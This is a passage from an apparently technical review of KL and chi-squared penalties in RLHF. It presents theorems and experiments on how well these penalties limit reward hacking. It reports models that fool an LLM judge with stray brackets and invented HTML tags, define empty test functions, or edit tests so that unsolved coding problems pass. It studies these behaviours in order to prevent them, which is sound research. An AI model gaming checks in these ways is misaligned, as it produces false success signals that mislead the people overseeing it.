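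Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the preference data covers well. The shortfall shrinks with √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C is 1 + χ² for the policy that χPO is compared with. DPO's corresponding guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy that it could produce. The proof assumes that:

- the responses in each comparison come from the reference;
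- differences in a true reward explain people's choices;
- rewards are bounded;
- the model can represent the best policy.

The best β depends on C, which developers do not know in advance. Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can give this kind of guarantee for preferences that do not come from a single reward, such as circular ones.

They tested χPO by training Pythia 1B to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge:

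| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two methods' best results differ by no more than the variation between seeds, but χPO tolerates long training and a badly chosen β much better. Some of this advantage comes from applying a stronger penalty, since χPO stayed much closer to the reference in KL at the same β.

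Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start instead from the correlation ρ between proxy and true reward on the reference's behaviour. If both rewards are measured in standard deviations under the reference, they prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²))/ρ.

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 and χ² of 4, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations. For the exploit policy above, with χ² near 100, the proxy gain would have to exceed 6 for the theorem to guarantee any improvement. The theorem holds for any kind of error, but applying it requires the correlation, which developers can only estimate. There may also be no policy for which the bound is positive.

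In their RLHF test, a larger reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. The starting policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. The gap between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between KL runs, so the results strongly support using a penalty but only weakly support choosing chi-squared over KL. However, chi-squared worked well over a wider range of coefficients.

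Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing the situations that two policies reach, not only the actions they choose in each. This makes no difference for single responses, but it mattered in a simulation of insulin treatment. Small changes in dosing led to very different glucose levels, and training with penalties on actions alone did not improve on the starting policy. The same problem could arise for language-model agents that take many steps.

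### What became of the chi-squared proposal

Chi-squared penalties have influenced research more than practice. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) includes the combined KL and chi-squared penalty as a variant of its method, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on Laidlaw and colleagues' framework. But Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used KL in 2026, and that many other kinds of regularisation have lasted only one generation of models.

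Some methods add a bonus to encourage the policy to try unfamiliar responses. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that, under a chi-squared penalty, a common form of this bonus pushes the policy back towards the reference policy instead.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a bad proxy reward without fixing it, and recommends correcting the reward instead. The same criticism applies to a chi-squared penalty. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, points out that if the reference policy gives two outputs the same probability, only the proxy reward determines which one training favors. Chi-squared cannot help here either, because it also depends only on probabilities.

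### A judge that the policy can fool

Some of the clearest evidence that KL helps comes from maths problems marked by a language model. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. In some runs, a program checked the answer. In others, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored each response from 1 to 5 after seeing the question and the correct answer. The table shows true accuracy on test problems at the end of training:

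| Penalty | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, policies learned to exploit the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger model lost nearly all its accuracy. The KL penalty prevented this, but the larger model still finished 17 points below the one trained with KL and a reliable checker. For the smaller model, the gain from KL was within the variation between seeds. The gradient penalty, which favours flat regions of the reward, did better than the KL penalty in every comparison.

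These are final accuracies. In the small model's run without a penalty, true accuracy peaked early and then fell, so stopping sooner would have avoided some of the drop. This experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the KL penalty from that of early stopping.

When a program checked the answers, the KL penalty made little difference to the larger model and lowered the smaller one's score by about 8 points. Training on a rule-based reward can still go wrong. The program also rewarded correct formatting, and without a penalty the small model focused too much on formatting. On the harder MATH problems, training without a penalty raised accuracy on the most difficult group from 11.7% to 15.2% in 250 steps, but accuracy fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. With the gradient penalty, it reached 16.2%.

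### Coding tests with exploitable graders

A policy can also pass a program's tests without solving the problem. The optimal policy under reverse KL keeps the reference's ratio between equally rewarded responses, so the share of accepted answers that are exploits depends on how often the reference solves the problem. If the reference solves it 10% of the time and produces an exploit once in a million attempts, exploits stay negligible. If it also solves the problem only once in a million attempts, half of the accepted answers will be exploits. A KL penalty therefore protects least on problems the reference rarely solves.

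*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested KL on programming problems of medium and high difficulty. Qwen3-4B could pass by defining its own empty test function, which the initial model never did. The table averages results over four system prompts, one of which forbade cheating:

| Training | True accuracy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 39.5% | 0% |
| GRPO | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| GRPO with a standard KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
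| GRPO with KL under the default prompt only | 44.2% | Almost 0% |

The standard penalty stopped the hacking but also removed most of the accuracy gain. The last method trained the model on the task under one system prompt and applied a reverse KL penalty only to its responses without a system prompt. This left the model freer to learn the task, yet it rarely cheated even under the training prompt. The paper suggests that the penalty made the exploit less likely in general, so it had fewer chances to appear and be reinforced during training. The accuracy figures vary by several points between runs, but the difference in hacking is far too large to be noise.

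A KL penalty can also prevent training from removing hacks. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), ordinary training was already making hacks a smaller share of accepted answers. Raising β to 0.3 cancelled this improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The paper concludes that the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference's mix of accepted answers, which helps only if that mix is better than the one training would reach. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) similarly concludes that the penalty guarantees a low rate of hacking only when the reference rarely hacks and the KL stays small, because it limits how much the policy changes but not in which direction.

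The reference does not always meet this condition. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on OpenAI's o4-mini's solutions to number puzzles. A model could pass these puzzles by editing the tests. The researchers kept only solutions that passed, but about 1.2% of these were cheats. Reinforcement learning then raised the hacking rate of two of the larger models from nearly zero to more than 80%. Neither model learned to hack when trained without the fine-tuning.

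The experiments did not include a KL penalty, but the formula shows how contaminated data would weaken one. If a model cheats once in a million responses before reinforcement learning, a policy that always cheats is about 13.8 nats away from it. If fine-tuning raises that rate to 1.2% and the fine-tuned model becomes the reference, the distance can be as little as 4.4 nats.
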